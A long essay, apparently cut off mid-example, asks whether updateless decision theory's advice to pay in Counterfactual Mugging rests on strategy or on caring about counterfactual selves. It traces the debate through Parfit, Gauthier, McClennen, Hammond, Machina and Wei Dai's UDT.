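# Is updatelessness a matter of strategy or of preferences? The role of caring about counterfactual selves

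## The disputed case: paying after the coin has fallen against you

The usual advice in decision theory is to learn what you can and then choose the action that looks best given what you know. An agent that follows this advice is updateful. An updateless agent instead chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what it now knows, even when its newer information makes that action look like a loss.

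People who defend updateless choice disagree about what makes it reasonable. Some hold the strategic reading, that it is good strategy for any agent, whatever the agent wants. Others hold the preference reading, that it makes sense only for an agent that still cares how things go for versions of itself in situations it knows did not happen. The debate has run since 2009, mostly among researchers and writers around the web forum LessWrong, who keep returning to one example.

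### The game

In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov (2009) asks the reader to imagine Omega, a being that reliably predicts people's choices and never lies. Omega tells you that it tossed a fair coin and that, because the coin came up tails, it is asking you for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay the $100 on tails. Nothing else depends on your answer.

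A branch is one way the situation could turn out, here heads or tails. The word does not imply that both branches are real. A policy is a rule for what to do after each possible observation. You have a decision to make only on tails, so there are two policies to compare. The natural way to compare them is ex ante, meaning from before the relevant observation, which here is seeing the coin.

| Policy | On tails | On heads | Average, ex ante |
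|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | +$4,950 |
| Refuse if asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The last column is 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950. The bet would be favourable even if Omega were much less reliable, so the difficulty does not come from doubts about Omega's powers. A payer gives up an expected $50 for an expected $5,000, and one commenter under the post worked out that even someone who sees only a one in a hundred chance that Omega is both honest and correct breaks even. If Omega is instead honest but errs equally often in both directions, so that some refusers collect by mistake, it has to be right more than 50.5 per cent of the time for paying to be the better policy.

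The difficulty is that you have seen tails. The $10,000 is gone whatever you do, and paying costs you $100.

Nesov designed the problem to rule out two easy reasons for paying. You hear of the game only after the toss, so you couldn't have signed a contract beforehand to lose $1,000 to a third party if you refused, which would have made paying Omega the cheaper option. Omega will also never come back. If it called every week, paying would be an ordinary investment in future visits. The LessWrong wiki's entry on counterfactual mugging credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and the forum's founder, with the observation that most people say yes once Omega is a regular part of the environment.

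On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs, each in its own world, so someone who sees tails might still pay for the sake of another real copy who saw heads. To rule out this reason, Nesov stipulates that the coin lands the same way in nearly all of those worlds. Some readers objected that such a coin is not fair. The reply was that fairness describes what a person knows about the coin. Whether a distant digit of pi is odd or even is fixed, but someone who has not computed it has no reason to favor either answer, so a bet on it is as fair to them as a bet on a coin.

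One commenter offered another reason to pay: if Omega predicts you by running a copy of you, you may be that copy, and then your paying brings about the $10,000. Another replied that Omega need not run a copy, since it might learn your decision just by checking which decision theory you follow. Someone who pays because she may be the copy is still updateful, since she has concluded from her present evidence that paying may do some good. The hard case is one where she is sure that paying has no benefit.

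### Why the two standard theories end in refusal

Updating on evidence means replacing your old probabilities with the ones that hold given what you have observed. Before Omega spoke, you gave heads a probability of one half, and now you give it zero.

Two theories dominate the subject. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. The theories recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, an older puzzle. You can take a closed box, or take both it and an open box that holds $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box if it foresaw that you would take only that one. A follower of CDT takes both boxes because the choice can't change what is already in the closed one, while a follower of EDT takes only the closed box because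 doing so is strong evidence that it holds the $1 million.

One might expect the follower of EDT to pay Omega too. Her paying is, after all, good evidence that Omega predicted she would pay, and so good evidence about what it would have done on heads. But she has already given heads a probability of zero, and news about what would have happened there is worth nothing to her. Her calculation, given tails, runs:

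- value of paying = 0 × 10,000 + 1 × (−100) = −100
- value of refusing = 0

The follower of CDT gets the same figures in fewer steps, because the only effect paying has on her is to leave her with $100 less.

The case troubles even people who are happy to take one box in Newcomb's problem. A one-boxer leaves with a million dollars, while someone who pays Omega ends up $100 poorer and knows this before she pays. Several commenters objected that they had approached Newcomb's problem wanting to win, and that here the winning move seemed to be keeping the money.

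*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023), a formal comparison of decision theories, separates two changes an agent would have to make to its reasoning in order to pay. The first is to choose among policies instead of single acts. This isn't enough by itself, because if the agent still gives heads a probability of zero, "pay if asked" scores −$100 and "refuse if asked" scores $0. The agent must also stop conditioning on what it has observed, which in this game means setting the probability of heads back to one half. The policy of paying then has an expected value of $4,950 again. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed later in 2009, combines the two changes.

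*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes a card game that has the same structure but needs no being like Omega. Alice receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states how probable he thinks it is that the card is high, and Alice loses the square of that probability in dollars. If she shows a low card, Bob's estimate drops to zero and she loses nothing. But Bob understands how Alice plays, so if she shows every low card, he knows that a hidden card is high, and she loses a whole dollar on those hands. Showing low cards therefore costs her 50 cents a hand on average, while always hiding them keeps Bob's estimate at one half and costs her 25 cents. When Alice holds a low card, she is in the position of someone who has seen the coin land tails. Hiding the card costs her 25 cents that she could save by showing it, and the policy of hiding low cards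 benefits her only when her card is high.

### Two people who pay

Two people, Anna and Beth, have both seen tails, and both hand Omega $100. Omega cannot tell them apart by their actions, but they give different reasons for paying.

Anna says that people who pay gain $4,950 on average, while people who refuse gain nothing. She would give a miser and a philanthropist the same advice, because she sees it as advice about how to get more of whatever you want. An early defender of paying argued similarly that if you want to be the sort of person who does a certain thing in a certain situation, you should do it when the situation arises.

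She has to explain why she should act on that average *now*, when all of its gain comes from a branch she knows did not happen. The refuser accepts every number in the table. One refuser, in the discussion under *Counterfactual Mugging*, said that they would have agreed while the chances were a half each, but added, "Now that they're 1 and 0, I have no reason to agree." Repeating that payers do better on average won't answer this objection, because the average includes the heads branch, and the dispute is over whether that branch still counts.

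Anna can fairly reply that the refuser has also begged the question, since scoring the two policies on tails alone is already updateful reasoning. She might add that removing heads leaves a different problem, in which a stranger just asks for $100. I think these replies bring the argument to a stalemate, which gives the refuser no reason to pay. Anna needs an argument that someone could accept while starting from the refuser's side. From 2019 onwards, writers tried to supply one by devising games in which the refuser ends up worse off however the coin lands.

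Beth gives another reason. She still cares about her counterfactual self, the version of her who would have seen heads, and she prefers a world-plan in which that person gets $10,000 and she loses $100 to one in which neither gets anything. The same idea appeared in a comment under the original post, which pointed out that an agent whose probabilities and values covered only the worlds where the coin lands tails would have no need to pay. On this view, anyone who does pay is paying a "tribute" to the part of their morality that covers the worlds where it landed heads.

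If Beth's reason is the right one, her decision depends on how much she cares about her counterfactual self. Suppose she values a dollar for that self at some fraction *w* of a dollar for herself. She pays when 10,000 × *w* is more than 100, which means *w* is above 0.01. Someone with a lower *w* refuses, and makes no mistake in refusing. Another early commenter looks much like such a person. They regarded their alternate selves as other people and saw little reason to give up $100 so that one of them could have $10,000, though they would probably do it for a million, as a kind of whimsy. Read as a measure of concern, that puts *w* somewhere between 0.0001 and 0.01. Anna would have trouble making sense of this answer, since both bets are very favorable before the coin is tossed.

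Beth's concern for her counterfactual self also needs explaining. People care about strangers on other continents, about the dead and about those not yet born, but all of these exist, did exist or will exist, whereas the Beth who saw heads never will. Nor does the actual Beth's payment cause anyone to receive money. It is also unclear why her concern should persist after she sees the coin, when most worries about what might happen end once one learns that it didn't. And if the concern is just something that Beth has and others lack, then updatelessness describes what people like Beth want and is no longer a requirement of rationality.

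Distinguishing the two readings requires a different agent, one who cares only about the branch she is in. When she faces Omega after the coin lands tails, Anna's reason for paying, if it is any good, applies to her in full, but Beth's gives her no reason to pay.

### What to do, what to promise and what to build

When Omega asks you to pay, you have to decide what to do now, after seeing the coin land tails. Many arguments for paying are about a slightly different question, either what you should have committed to beforehand or what kind of agent you should build.

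There is little dispute that someone who knows of the game in advance and can bind herself to pay should do so. CDT and EDT both recommend it, but they differ on timing. A follower of CDT will bind herself only before Omega makes its prediction, because a later promise cannot affect that prediction. A follower of EDT will do so at any point before she learns how the coin fell, because her promise is still evidence that Omega predicted she would pay.

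What she should commit to also depends on whom she expects to meet. One commenter invented No-mega, who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If No-mega appears with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, a payer can expect $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and a refuser $10,000 × *p*, so paying is the better policy as long as *p* is below about a third. Some took this to show that promising and paying are separate matters, because No-mega is no longer a possibility once Omega is asking for the money. But No-mega also responds to what a person would do, whether or not they promised anything. Someone who seriously expects to meet No-mega therefore has a reason to be a refuser as well as a reason not to promise to pay.

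To conclude that you should pay because you should have promised to, you need a further principle, called dynamic consistency. Wolfgang Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* states it this way: you could rationally settle on a plan in advance if and only if you could rationally carry it out. If that is right, the expected gain of $4,950 from promising is also reason to pay on tails. Nesov's readers disagreed about this immediately. Some said that for a rational agent "what would you do?" and "what would you want to have promised?" are the same question. Others said that a precommitment is by definition made before the toss, and Omega asks for the money after it. The disagreement persists. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni doubts that a person's earlier and later selves are a single decision-maker.

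Nesov's version extends the principle further than usual, because you had never heard of the game and so had made no earlier promise. You are supposed to honour a plan that you *would* have made. *Embedded Agency* notes that UDT makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee all the situations that might arise.

The question of what kind of agent to build came from work on artificial intelligence. In the interview *Christiano decision theory excerpt*, Robert Wiblin suggested that people in these circles began with AI and then wondered how far the same reasoning applied to humans. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought this was broadly right, though he was not certain. A designer who fixes how an agent will decide before the coin is flipped has good reason to want one that pays, because heads and tails are both still possible and the expected gain from paying is $4,950.

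A commenter on Nesov's post who worked on AI drew a stronger conclusion, that there is little point in studying agents that refuse in such cases because they will rewrite themselves into agents that pay. This holds for an agent considering coins that have not yet landed. But an updateful agent that has just seen tails would keep the $100 and then, if it expected to meet Omega again, rewrite itself to pay in future. An agent can consistently refuse today, promise to pay tomorrow and build agents that pay. Since Omega never returns in Nesov's version, such an agent never pays.

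## Before 2009: keeping to a plan and caring about what might have been

Long before the thought experiments about Omega, philosophers and economists argued about whether people should keep to a good plan when, partway through, they would rather drop it. Some argued that people who keep to their plans get more of what they want, and were working towards the strategic reading. Others defended keeping to the plan for people who care about more than what can still happen, such as the chances someone had along the way, and were working towards something close to the preference reading.

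### A promise made in the desert

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines that his car has broken down in a desert at midnight. He stops the only other driver in the area and offers her a large reward to take him home. He can't pay until they get there, so for now he can only promise. Unfortunately, he never does anything that he expects to be worse for him, and he is also a hopeless liar. The rest follows in four steps:

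1. Once he is home, paying would only cost him money, so he would not pay.
2. He knows this about himself while he is still in the desert.
3. Because he cannot lie convincingly, the driver can tell that his promise is worthless.
4. She drives off without him.

Suppose the rescue is worth $1 million to the traveller and the reward is $1,000. A traveller who would keep his promise ends up $999,000 ahead, while one who would break it stays in the desert. But any traveller who is already home is $1,000 better off if he doesn't pay.

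Parfit concluded that he would have good reason to make himself trustworthy if he could, but not that paying would then be rational. To show the difference, he borrowed a case from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, and because he no longer responds to threats, the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Taking the drug was sensible, but that does not make it sensible for the man, under its influence, to urge the robber to shoot.

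David Gauthier, another philosopher, took the opposite view. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986) he argued that we should judge dispositions by how well they serve the person who has them, and that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. His example is a person who cooperates with anyone she expects to cooperate in return, even where she could gain by cheating. Other people can partly see what she is like, so they offer her deals that they would not offer a cheat. Gauthier says nothing about what she wants the proceeds for, and in that respect his argument is the same as Anna's for paying Omega.

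Gauthier also applied the idea to nuclear deterrence. A country threatens to retaliate if attacked, and the threat will probably prevent an attack. If the attack comes anyway, retaliating does the country no good. Gauthier argued in 1984 that if it was rational to form the intention to retaliate, it was rational to carry it out. This case is much closer to counterfactual mugging than the desert case is, because the policy benefits the country only in the branch where the attack never comes.

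Gauthier later changed his mind. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he held that you should go through with a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. The traveller passes this test because, although he is $1,000 poorer, he would otherwise still be in the desert. The country whose threat failed does not pass, and neither does someone who pays Omega after seeing tails, since she would have kept her $100 if she had never been the kind of person who pays. The revised test therefore supports keeping a promise after you have benefited from it, but not paying for a benefit that nobody received.

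### Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choice

Economists had a vocabulary for these situations by the time Parfit was writing. Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) takes the distinction between myopic and sophisticated choice from a 1956 article by Robert Strotz. McClennen added resolute choice. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* illustrates all three with an example by the economist Peter Hammond. A woman would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop. Her second choice is never to start, and her last is to become an addict. She knows that once she has started, she will prefer to carry on.

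If she is myopic, she starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. If she is sophisticated, she treats her future preferences as a fact, sees that she would not stop, and never starts. If she is resolute, she starts and then stops as planned, even though by then she would rather continue.

The drug changes what she wants, whereas an agent facing Omega wants the same things throughout and learns only how the coin fell. McClennen's money example is therefore a better guide to Omega's case. It adapts choices that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky studied. You may enter a draw in which you have a 66 per cent chance of getting nothing. If you avoid that outcome, you choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 with probability 33/34 and otherwise nothing. Instead of entering the draw, you may take a side option that pays $2,401 with probability 34 per cent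 and $1 otherwise.

Suppose that, like many people, you would take a certain $2,400 over the gamble if someone offered you the choice. Before the draw, though, you compare a 34 per cent chance of $2,400 with a 33 per cent chance of $2,500, and you prefer the chance of $2,500. One percentage point seems little to give up when neither prize is likely.

| Approach | Before the draw | After surviving it | Overall prospect |
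|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Enters, planning to gamble | Takes the certain money | 34% chance of $2,400, otherwise $0 |
| Sophisticated | Takes the side option | Has nothing left to choose | 34% chance of $2,401, otherwise $1 |
| Resolute | Enters, planning to gamble | Gambles | 33% chance of $2,500, otherwise $0 |

The myopic person ends up with a dollar less than the sophisticated one, whatever happens in the draw. The sophisticated person avoids that loss, but only by giving up the plan she liked best. The resolute person carries that plan out. McClennen bases his practical case for resolute choice on this advantage, without telling her to want anything new. He points out that someone who can keep to her plans has better prospects, by her own ranking, than someone who has to choose her plans expecting not to follow them.

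Her later self still needs a reason to cooperate. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen answers that the later self has an incentive to keep the earlier self's resolve when resolute choice gives the best outcome for the two selves together. This works well for Parfit's traveller because, at his front door, he would still rather be home and pay than be back in the desert.

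It works less well in McClennen's own money example. If the resolute person survives the draw and considers her position afresh, she prefers even $2,400 for certain to the gamble she now faces, so she would rather have taken the side option, which would now be paying her $2,401. If she doesn't survive the draw, she has nothing, and the side option would have given her a dollar. Either way, she later wishes she had taken the side option, and the plan is best only from where she stood at the start. Someone who pays Omega doesn't have this regret in both cases, because she is delighted with the policy if she sees heads, but on tails she has the same trouble finding an incentive to keep to it.

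McClennen can reply that she shouldn't consider her position afresh, since she is in the middle of a plan. Many philosophers think that this gives the earlier self too much authority. According to *Aggregating utility across time*, the most popular view is that, when thinking about your future choices, you should treat your future self as you would a different agent. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* compares a person's successive selves to two players in a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Each may know that joint cooperation would be an improvement, but neither can bring it about alone. Likewise, even if a sequence of choices would be best overall, that need not be a reason to make the one choice you now control. Defenders of time-slice rationality later built a general view on this separation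 between a person's selves.

### Hammond: only what can still happen matters

Economists draw situations like McClennen's as decision trees, which branch wherever the person makes a choice or a chance event occurs. Hammond's principle is that we should value acts only by their consequences. For someone partway through a tree, this means considering only the branches still ahead. McClennen isolated this requirement and called it separability. It requires you to choose, at any point in the tree, as you would if the tree began there. Someone who refuses Omega because heads can no longer happen is relying on separability.

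The decision theorist Howard Raiffa gave an example in 1968 that makes the principle look like common sense. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, and at nine o'clock you will draw one. An orange ball wins a fixed prize. A white ball gives you a choice between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. At 8.55 you have to announce what you will choose if you draw white. At 9.05, having drawn white, you choose. Raiffa asks whether your choice should depend on what the orange balls would have paid, and whether your answer at 8.55 should differ from your answer at 9.05. The natural answer to both questions is no.

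Many people's preferences don't fit those answers. Suppose an orange ball would also pay $1 million. Then planning to take the certain million guarantees you $1 million, and most people prefer that to a plan that leaves a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Now suppose an orange ball would pay nothing. The plans then give you an 11 per cent chance of $1 million or a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, and most people prefer the second. This pattern is called the Allais paradox. It violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, the standard theory in which you multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results. The axiom says that if you prefer one lottery to another, mixing both in the same proportion with a third lottery should not change your preference.

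At 9.05, once you have drawn a white ball and the orange balls are left out of consideration, the two situations are identical, so you want the same thing in both, either the certain million or the gamble. Someone with the usual preferences therefore breaks the plan she made in one of them. Hammond blamed her preferences. He showed that a person who follows his principle and also keeps to her plans must satisfy the independence axiom, and he took this as a justification of the axiom. Expected utility maximisers never have this trouble with the urn, because what orange would have paid doesn't affect which plan they prefer.

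### Machina: a risk you have already run

In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, the economist Mark Machina (1989) objected to ignoring the branches that did not happen. He argued that Hammond's principle, which ignores them, assumes what it is supposed to prove. You could safely ignore those branches if your preferences had the form that expected utility theory requires. The disputed preferences do not have this form, so ignoring the branches amounts to replacing your preferences with different ones halfway through. Machina describes a risk that you ran but that did not come to pass as "gone in the sense of having been consumed". It is over, but it was part of what you chose, and it may still affect how you rank the remaining options.

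In Raiffa's urn, at 9.05 you keep the 89 per cent chance of an orange ball in the calculation and treat it as a risk you have already borne. You then compare the same two complete plans as at 8.55 and get the same answer, so you keep to your plan without being an expected utility maximiser. Lotito regards this as substantially equivalent to resolute choice, and the two agents do behave alike. But McClennen's agent holds to a resolve against what she would now choose afresh, whereas on Machina's account the agent prefers to carry on with the plan, once we describe her preferences properly.

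Machina's best-known example is a mother who has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than hand it to either one. Peter Diamond had used a similar case in 1967 against a form of utilitarianism. The mother tosses the coin and Abigail wins. Benjamin then reminds his mother that she prefers tossing a coin to giving Abigail the treat, and asks her to toss again. She refuses, because he has had his chance.

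By Hammond's principle, Benjamin has a point. The first toss is over, she still has the treat, and her choice now looks just like the one she faced before. Suppose she scores a plan by multiplying the two children's chances of getting the treat. Giving it straight to Abigail scores 1 × 0 = 0, and a coin toss scores ½ × ½ = ¼. If she ignores the first toss, the same scores apply afterwards, so she should toss again. The same reasoning applies after every later toss, so neither child ever gets the treat.

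If she keeps the first toss in the calculation, giving the treat to Abigail completes a plan that gave each child an even chance, which scores ¼. If she granted Benjamin's request, he would get the treat if he won the first toss, or lost it and won the second. His chance would be ¾ and Abigail's ¼, so the score would fall to 3/16. Bradley and Stefánsson give the same odds in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* to explain why a second toss would be unfair.

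The calculation assumes that if Benjamin had won the first toss, his mother would have given him the treat at once. If she would instead have granted Abigail a second toss, the chances stay even and the second toss is not unfair. So whether she treats the children fairly now depends on what she would have done had the coin landed the other way. Her responses to the two outcomes form a policy in the sense used for Omega's game, and a mother who cares about fairness has to remember the outcome that did not happen in order to know which policy she is following.

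Bradley and Stefánsson argue that those past chances still matter to the mother because having a fair chance can be good for someone in itself, even if the coin goes against them. If she ignored the result, she would take that benefit away. To show what goes wrong for people who can't take such benefits into account, they describe a version in which a planner can give a good to one person, or toss a coin between two others at a small loss to whoever receives it. Once the coin has landed, giving the whole good to the first person is more efficient. A sophisticated planner who counts only what lies ahead foresees this, and so never tosses the coin. Bradley and Stefánsson find this far too pessimistic, because people use coins to settle such matters all the time and then stick to the result.

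A defender of Hammond can accept all this and say that the mother's outcomes have been badly described. "Abigail gets the treat after winning a fair toss" is a different outcome from "Abigail gets the treat because her mother ignored the toss", and the mother prefers the first. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that this brings her formally into line with the principle. But if the whole history of a choice can be part of its outcome, hardly any behaviour violates a rule to consider only outcomes. Redescribing the outcomes also explains her conduct entirely by her preferences, as the preference reading does.

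Bradley and Stefánsson do not defend every plan in this way. In an example from Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or green in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, because the chance of red is known to be one third, while the chance of black could be anything from zero to two thirds. They also prefer betting on "black or green", with a known chance of two thirds, to betting on "red or green". If they learn before the final choice that the ball drawn isn't green, both choices become a choice between red and black, and the chance of red could now be anything from one third to one. Someone who planned to bet on red because its chance was known has lost her reason for doing so. Bradley and Stefánsson think that if she kept to the plan, she would just be refusing to take account of what she has learned.

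This limits what the mother's example can show. She has a reason to respect the first toss because it gave her children something that she still values. The person with Ellsberg's urn has nothing comparable to protect. A defender of the strategic reading would have to say that good plans bind both of them, whereas a defender of the preference reading can readily accept that only the mother should stick to hers.

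### What each of them has to give up

Hammond keeps separability and requires people to stick to their plans, so he has to call a common and fairly stubborn pattern of preferences irrational. Strotz's sophisticated planner can have such preferences and still never break a plan, but she ranks her plans differently depending on whether she has to carry them out herself. She would choose the 33 per cent chance of $2,500 if a machine did the gambling for her, but she rejects it when she has to do the gambling herself later. The myopic chooser is inconsistent and loses a dollar for nothing.

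McClennen and Machina both give up separability, so they have to accept that two people with the same options may rationally choose differently because of possibilities that can no longer happen. They also have to explain where the decision tree begins. If Benjamin also lost a toss for yesterday's treat, his mother has to decide whether that toss should count toward today's decision, and neither counting everything nor counting only today is obviously right. An updateless agent similarly has to decide how much of her knowledge to set aside.

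Machina's agent also differs from Beth, who pays Omega for the sake of her counterfactual self. When Raiffa's player draws a white ball and thinks about the orange ones, she is comparing the million in front of her with what she herself might have had. She isn't trying to make anyone in the orange branch richer, and she couldn't, because the orange prize stays the same whatever she does after drawing white. The mother does care about other people, but they are her two actual children, and she protects the chance that each of them actually had.

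Omega changes this, because what it pays on heads depends on what you would do on tails. Someone who maximises expected money has no difficulty with Raiffa's urn or McClennen's draw. In counterfactual mugging, however, she plans to pay Omega if asked, then refuses if she looks only at what can still happen. She breaks her plan even though she satisfies the independence axiom. Hammond thought such a person was safe, but his result assumes that nothing in one branch depends on what a person would do in another.

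## 2009–2010: updateless decision theory and the strategic case for paying

In August 2009, five months after Nesov posted the game about Omega, Wei Dai proposed a decision theory that covers the games Hammond's result leaves out. His LessWrong post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*, describes what people now call updateless decision theory (UDT), although according to the *Timeline of decision theory*, the post did not use that name.

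Dai asks the reader to take the position of an AI's decision algorithm, a program S that takes everything the AI remembers and perceives as input and returns an output. If S returns "pay" for some input, then every program that runs S or a logically equivalent copy on that input also gets "pay". If Omega predicts the AI by working out what S would return, its prediction depends on that output too. Dai treats the physical world as a program that runs S at certain points, so by choosing an output, the AI chooses how all these programs turn out.

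### The procedure

In the form that Dai had reached by early 2010, the theory works in five steps:

1. List the possible worlds. In Omega's game there are two, one for heads and one for tails.
2. Give each world *w* the probability P(*w*) that it had before the agent observed anything, and never change it.
3. For each policy π, work out what would happen in each world if the agent followed it. U(outcome of π in *w*) is the value of that outcome to the agent.
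4. Multiply each value by the probability of its world and add up the results: EU(π) = Σ P(*w*) × U(outcome of π in *w*).
5. Find the policy with the highest total, and do what it prescribes for the observation at hand.

In Dai's own treatment of counterfactual mugging, the agent starts with $100 and values every dollar equally. With tails first and heads second, as in Nesov's version of the game, the totals are:

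- pay if asked: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = 5,050
- refuse if asked: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100

Paying has an expected value $4,950 higher than refusing, the same margin as before. After seeing tails, the agent knows which part of its policy to carry out, but it still assigns heads a probability of one half.

These totals hold only if Omega's prediction matches what the agent does. The agent has to establish that match by examining how Omega predicts, but nobody had a general account of how to handle uncertainty about such mathematical facts. Dai assigned this reasoning to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and left its workings as an open problem.

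### Why a UDT agent can still play blackjack

A theory that never updates sounds useless for everyday decisions. One reader of the 2010 LessWrong post *Another attempt to explain UDT* objected that a gambler deciding how to play her hand doesn't need to think about the cards she might have drawn.

Dai had already given an example that answers this. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Someone draws them one at a time without replacement, and before each draw the AI states a probability that the next ball is red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. The best policy is to state the proportion of red balls left, which is 1/2 at the start, 4/9 after one red ball and 3/8 after two. An ordinary updateful reasoner would give the same answers.

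The two agree because the AI's answer after seeing a red ball affects its score only in worlds where the first ball was red. In the other worlds it receives a different input, so this answer doesn't change what those worlds add to the total. Weighted by probability, the second ball is also red in four ninths of the worlds where the first was red.

The same reasoning applies to any observation. The sum in step 4 has two parts, one for the worlds where the agent makes the observation and one for the worlds where it doesn't. If the agent's response cannot change the second part, only the first part matters to its choice. Updating would multiply every probability in the first part by the same number, so the same response would still come out best. In blackjack, the hands you didn't draw pay the same however you play the one you did, so a UDT agent plays the same way as an agent that updates.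 Omega's game is different because the agent's response to tails determines whether the heads world contributes $5,000 or nothing to the sum.

### From single acts to whole policies

In the first version of the theory, now called UDT1, the agent looks for the best output for the input it has received, while keeping its original probabilities. It does not compare whole policies, but it doesn't need to in counterfactual mugging, where it has a decision to make only if the coin lands tails.

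LessWrong's reference entry *Updateless Decision Theory* describes a game where it is not enough. Someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and asks it to choose between $10 and $20. The person also simulates what the agent would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two choices differ.

| Answer on heads | Answer on tails | Payment, whichever way the coin lands |
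|---|---|---|
| $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $20 | $20 | $20 |
| $10 | $20 | $0 |
| $20 | $10 | $0 |

Suppose a UDT1 agent sees heads. It chooses only its answer on heads, so it has to guess what it would have said on tails. If it thinks it would have said $20 with probability *q*, then saying $20 is worth 20 × *q* and saying $10 is worth 10 × (1 − *q*). When *q* is below one third, it says $10. An agent that makes the same guess on tails also says $10, which confirms its low expectations, and it gets $10 when it could have had $20.

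In February 2010, Dai published a repaired version, UDT1.1, which compares all four rows of the table and picks the second. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the change formally. A UDT1 agent estimates how the world would go if it returned a particular output to a particular input, while a UDT1.1 agent estimates how the world would go if it followed a complete mapping from inputs to outputs. The UDT1.1 agent can find the best mapping before it receives any input and, if it remembers the result, never has to calculate expected utility again. Some readers thought the repair unnecessary, because a UDT1 agent with the right mathematical intuition would coordinate anyway. Others replied that this amounted to writing the solution in by hand.

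The repair has limited bearing on the dispute between Anna and Beth. In the $10-or-$20 game, an agent that sees heads receives its $20 in the heads branch, so it has reason to coordinate with its counterfactual self even if it doesn't care what that self receives and no longer gives tails any probability. The other part of the theory, keeping the original probabilities, makes an agent pay Omega for something that only the heads branch receives.

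### The argument from reflective consistency

Defenders of UDT needed a reason for keeping those probabilities that would appeal to an agent with any goals whatsoever. They found one in reflective consistency. An agent is reflectively consistent if, on examining its own way of deciding, it would not want to replace it. The argument runs:

1. An updateful agent that foresees games like Omega's, and can rewrite itself, would rewrite itself to pay.
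2. A way of deciding that recommends its own replacement is defective.
3. An agent should therefore decide from the start in the way it would have chosen for itself.
4. So it should pay Omega after seeing tails, whether or not it ever made a commitment.

LessWrong's entry adds the practical concern that an AI whose plans conflict with its later choices has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky. A UDT agent has no such incentive, because it already behaves as if it had made every commitment it would have liked to make, including those it didn't think of beforehand.

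The entry also applies the idea to threats. Alice warns Bob that she will hunt him down if he steals from her. If he steals anyway, retaliating would only leave her worse off, so in standard game theory her threat is not credible. Under UDT she retaliates if a reputation for doing so makes theft rare enough that she seldom has to. This is the deterrence policy that Gauthier defended in 1984 and later gave up.

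### What an updateful agent would turn itself into

An updateful agent would rewrite itself to pay in future games, but not for a coin it has already seen land tails. If it follows causal decision theory, it also would not rewrite itself to pay in games where Omega has already made its prediction. Self-modification therefore produces an agent that behaves updatelessly only about events after a certain date. UDT has no such date, so anyone who defends it by appealing to self-modification has to explain why the agent should treat its past like its future.

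Some agents also have reason not to become updateless. A comment added to *Another attempt to explain UDT* thirteen years later imagines a population of UDT agents, or agents much like them, that play the prisoners' dilemma in random pairs. They cooperate because each expects the other to reason as it does. A mutation then turns one of them into a follower of causal decision theory. Everyone knows this has happened, but nobody knows to whom. The others keep cooperating, since any given opponent is probably not the mutant, while the mutant betrays its partners and does better than they do. It would be foolish to turn itself back. The comment doesn't conclude that UDT is wrong, but the example shows that whether an agent wants to adopt the theory can depend on which other agents it interacts with.

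### Whether wanting to be replaced is a defect

A decision theory can recommend its own replacement for reasons that don't count against it. In the discussion of *Counterfactual Mugging*, one commenter imagined a being that kills your family unless you are an "Alphabetic Decision Theorist". Every other theory would then recommend that you switch. A defender of UDT can answer that this being punishes people for how they decide, whereas Omega responds only to what they would do, and anyone is free to pay. That reply is fair, and it limits the defender's claim to games in which only behaviour matters.

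UDT1.1 has trouble passing its own test even within those games. In one version of Newcomb's problem, the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. The predictor reasons that the agent will simulate it, discover what it predicted and then take both boxes, since the contents of the closed box are settled by that point, so it leaves the closed box empty. A UDT1.1 agent is updateless about what it observes, but it still updates on mathematical facts it works out for itself, including the result of the simulation. If it foresaw the problem, it would want to become an agent that ignores the result. An obvious remedy is to be updateless about mathematics as well, but how to do that without causing other trouble is an open problem, according to the comment of thirteen years later, which also discusses this case.

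Philosophers were examining the same premise in work on binding, the ability to commit oneself irrevocably to a future course of action. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne had begun the discussion in 2004 with *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*. Meacham (2010) retells one of their cases in *Binding and Its Consequences*. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to Eve one by one, faster and faster, so that he has offered them all after two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her. If she accepts infinitely many, she is expelled from Eden, which is worth −10 to her.

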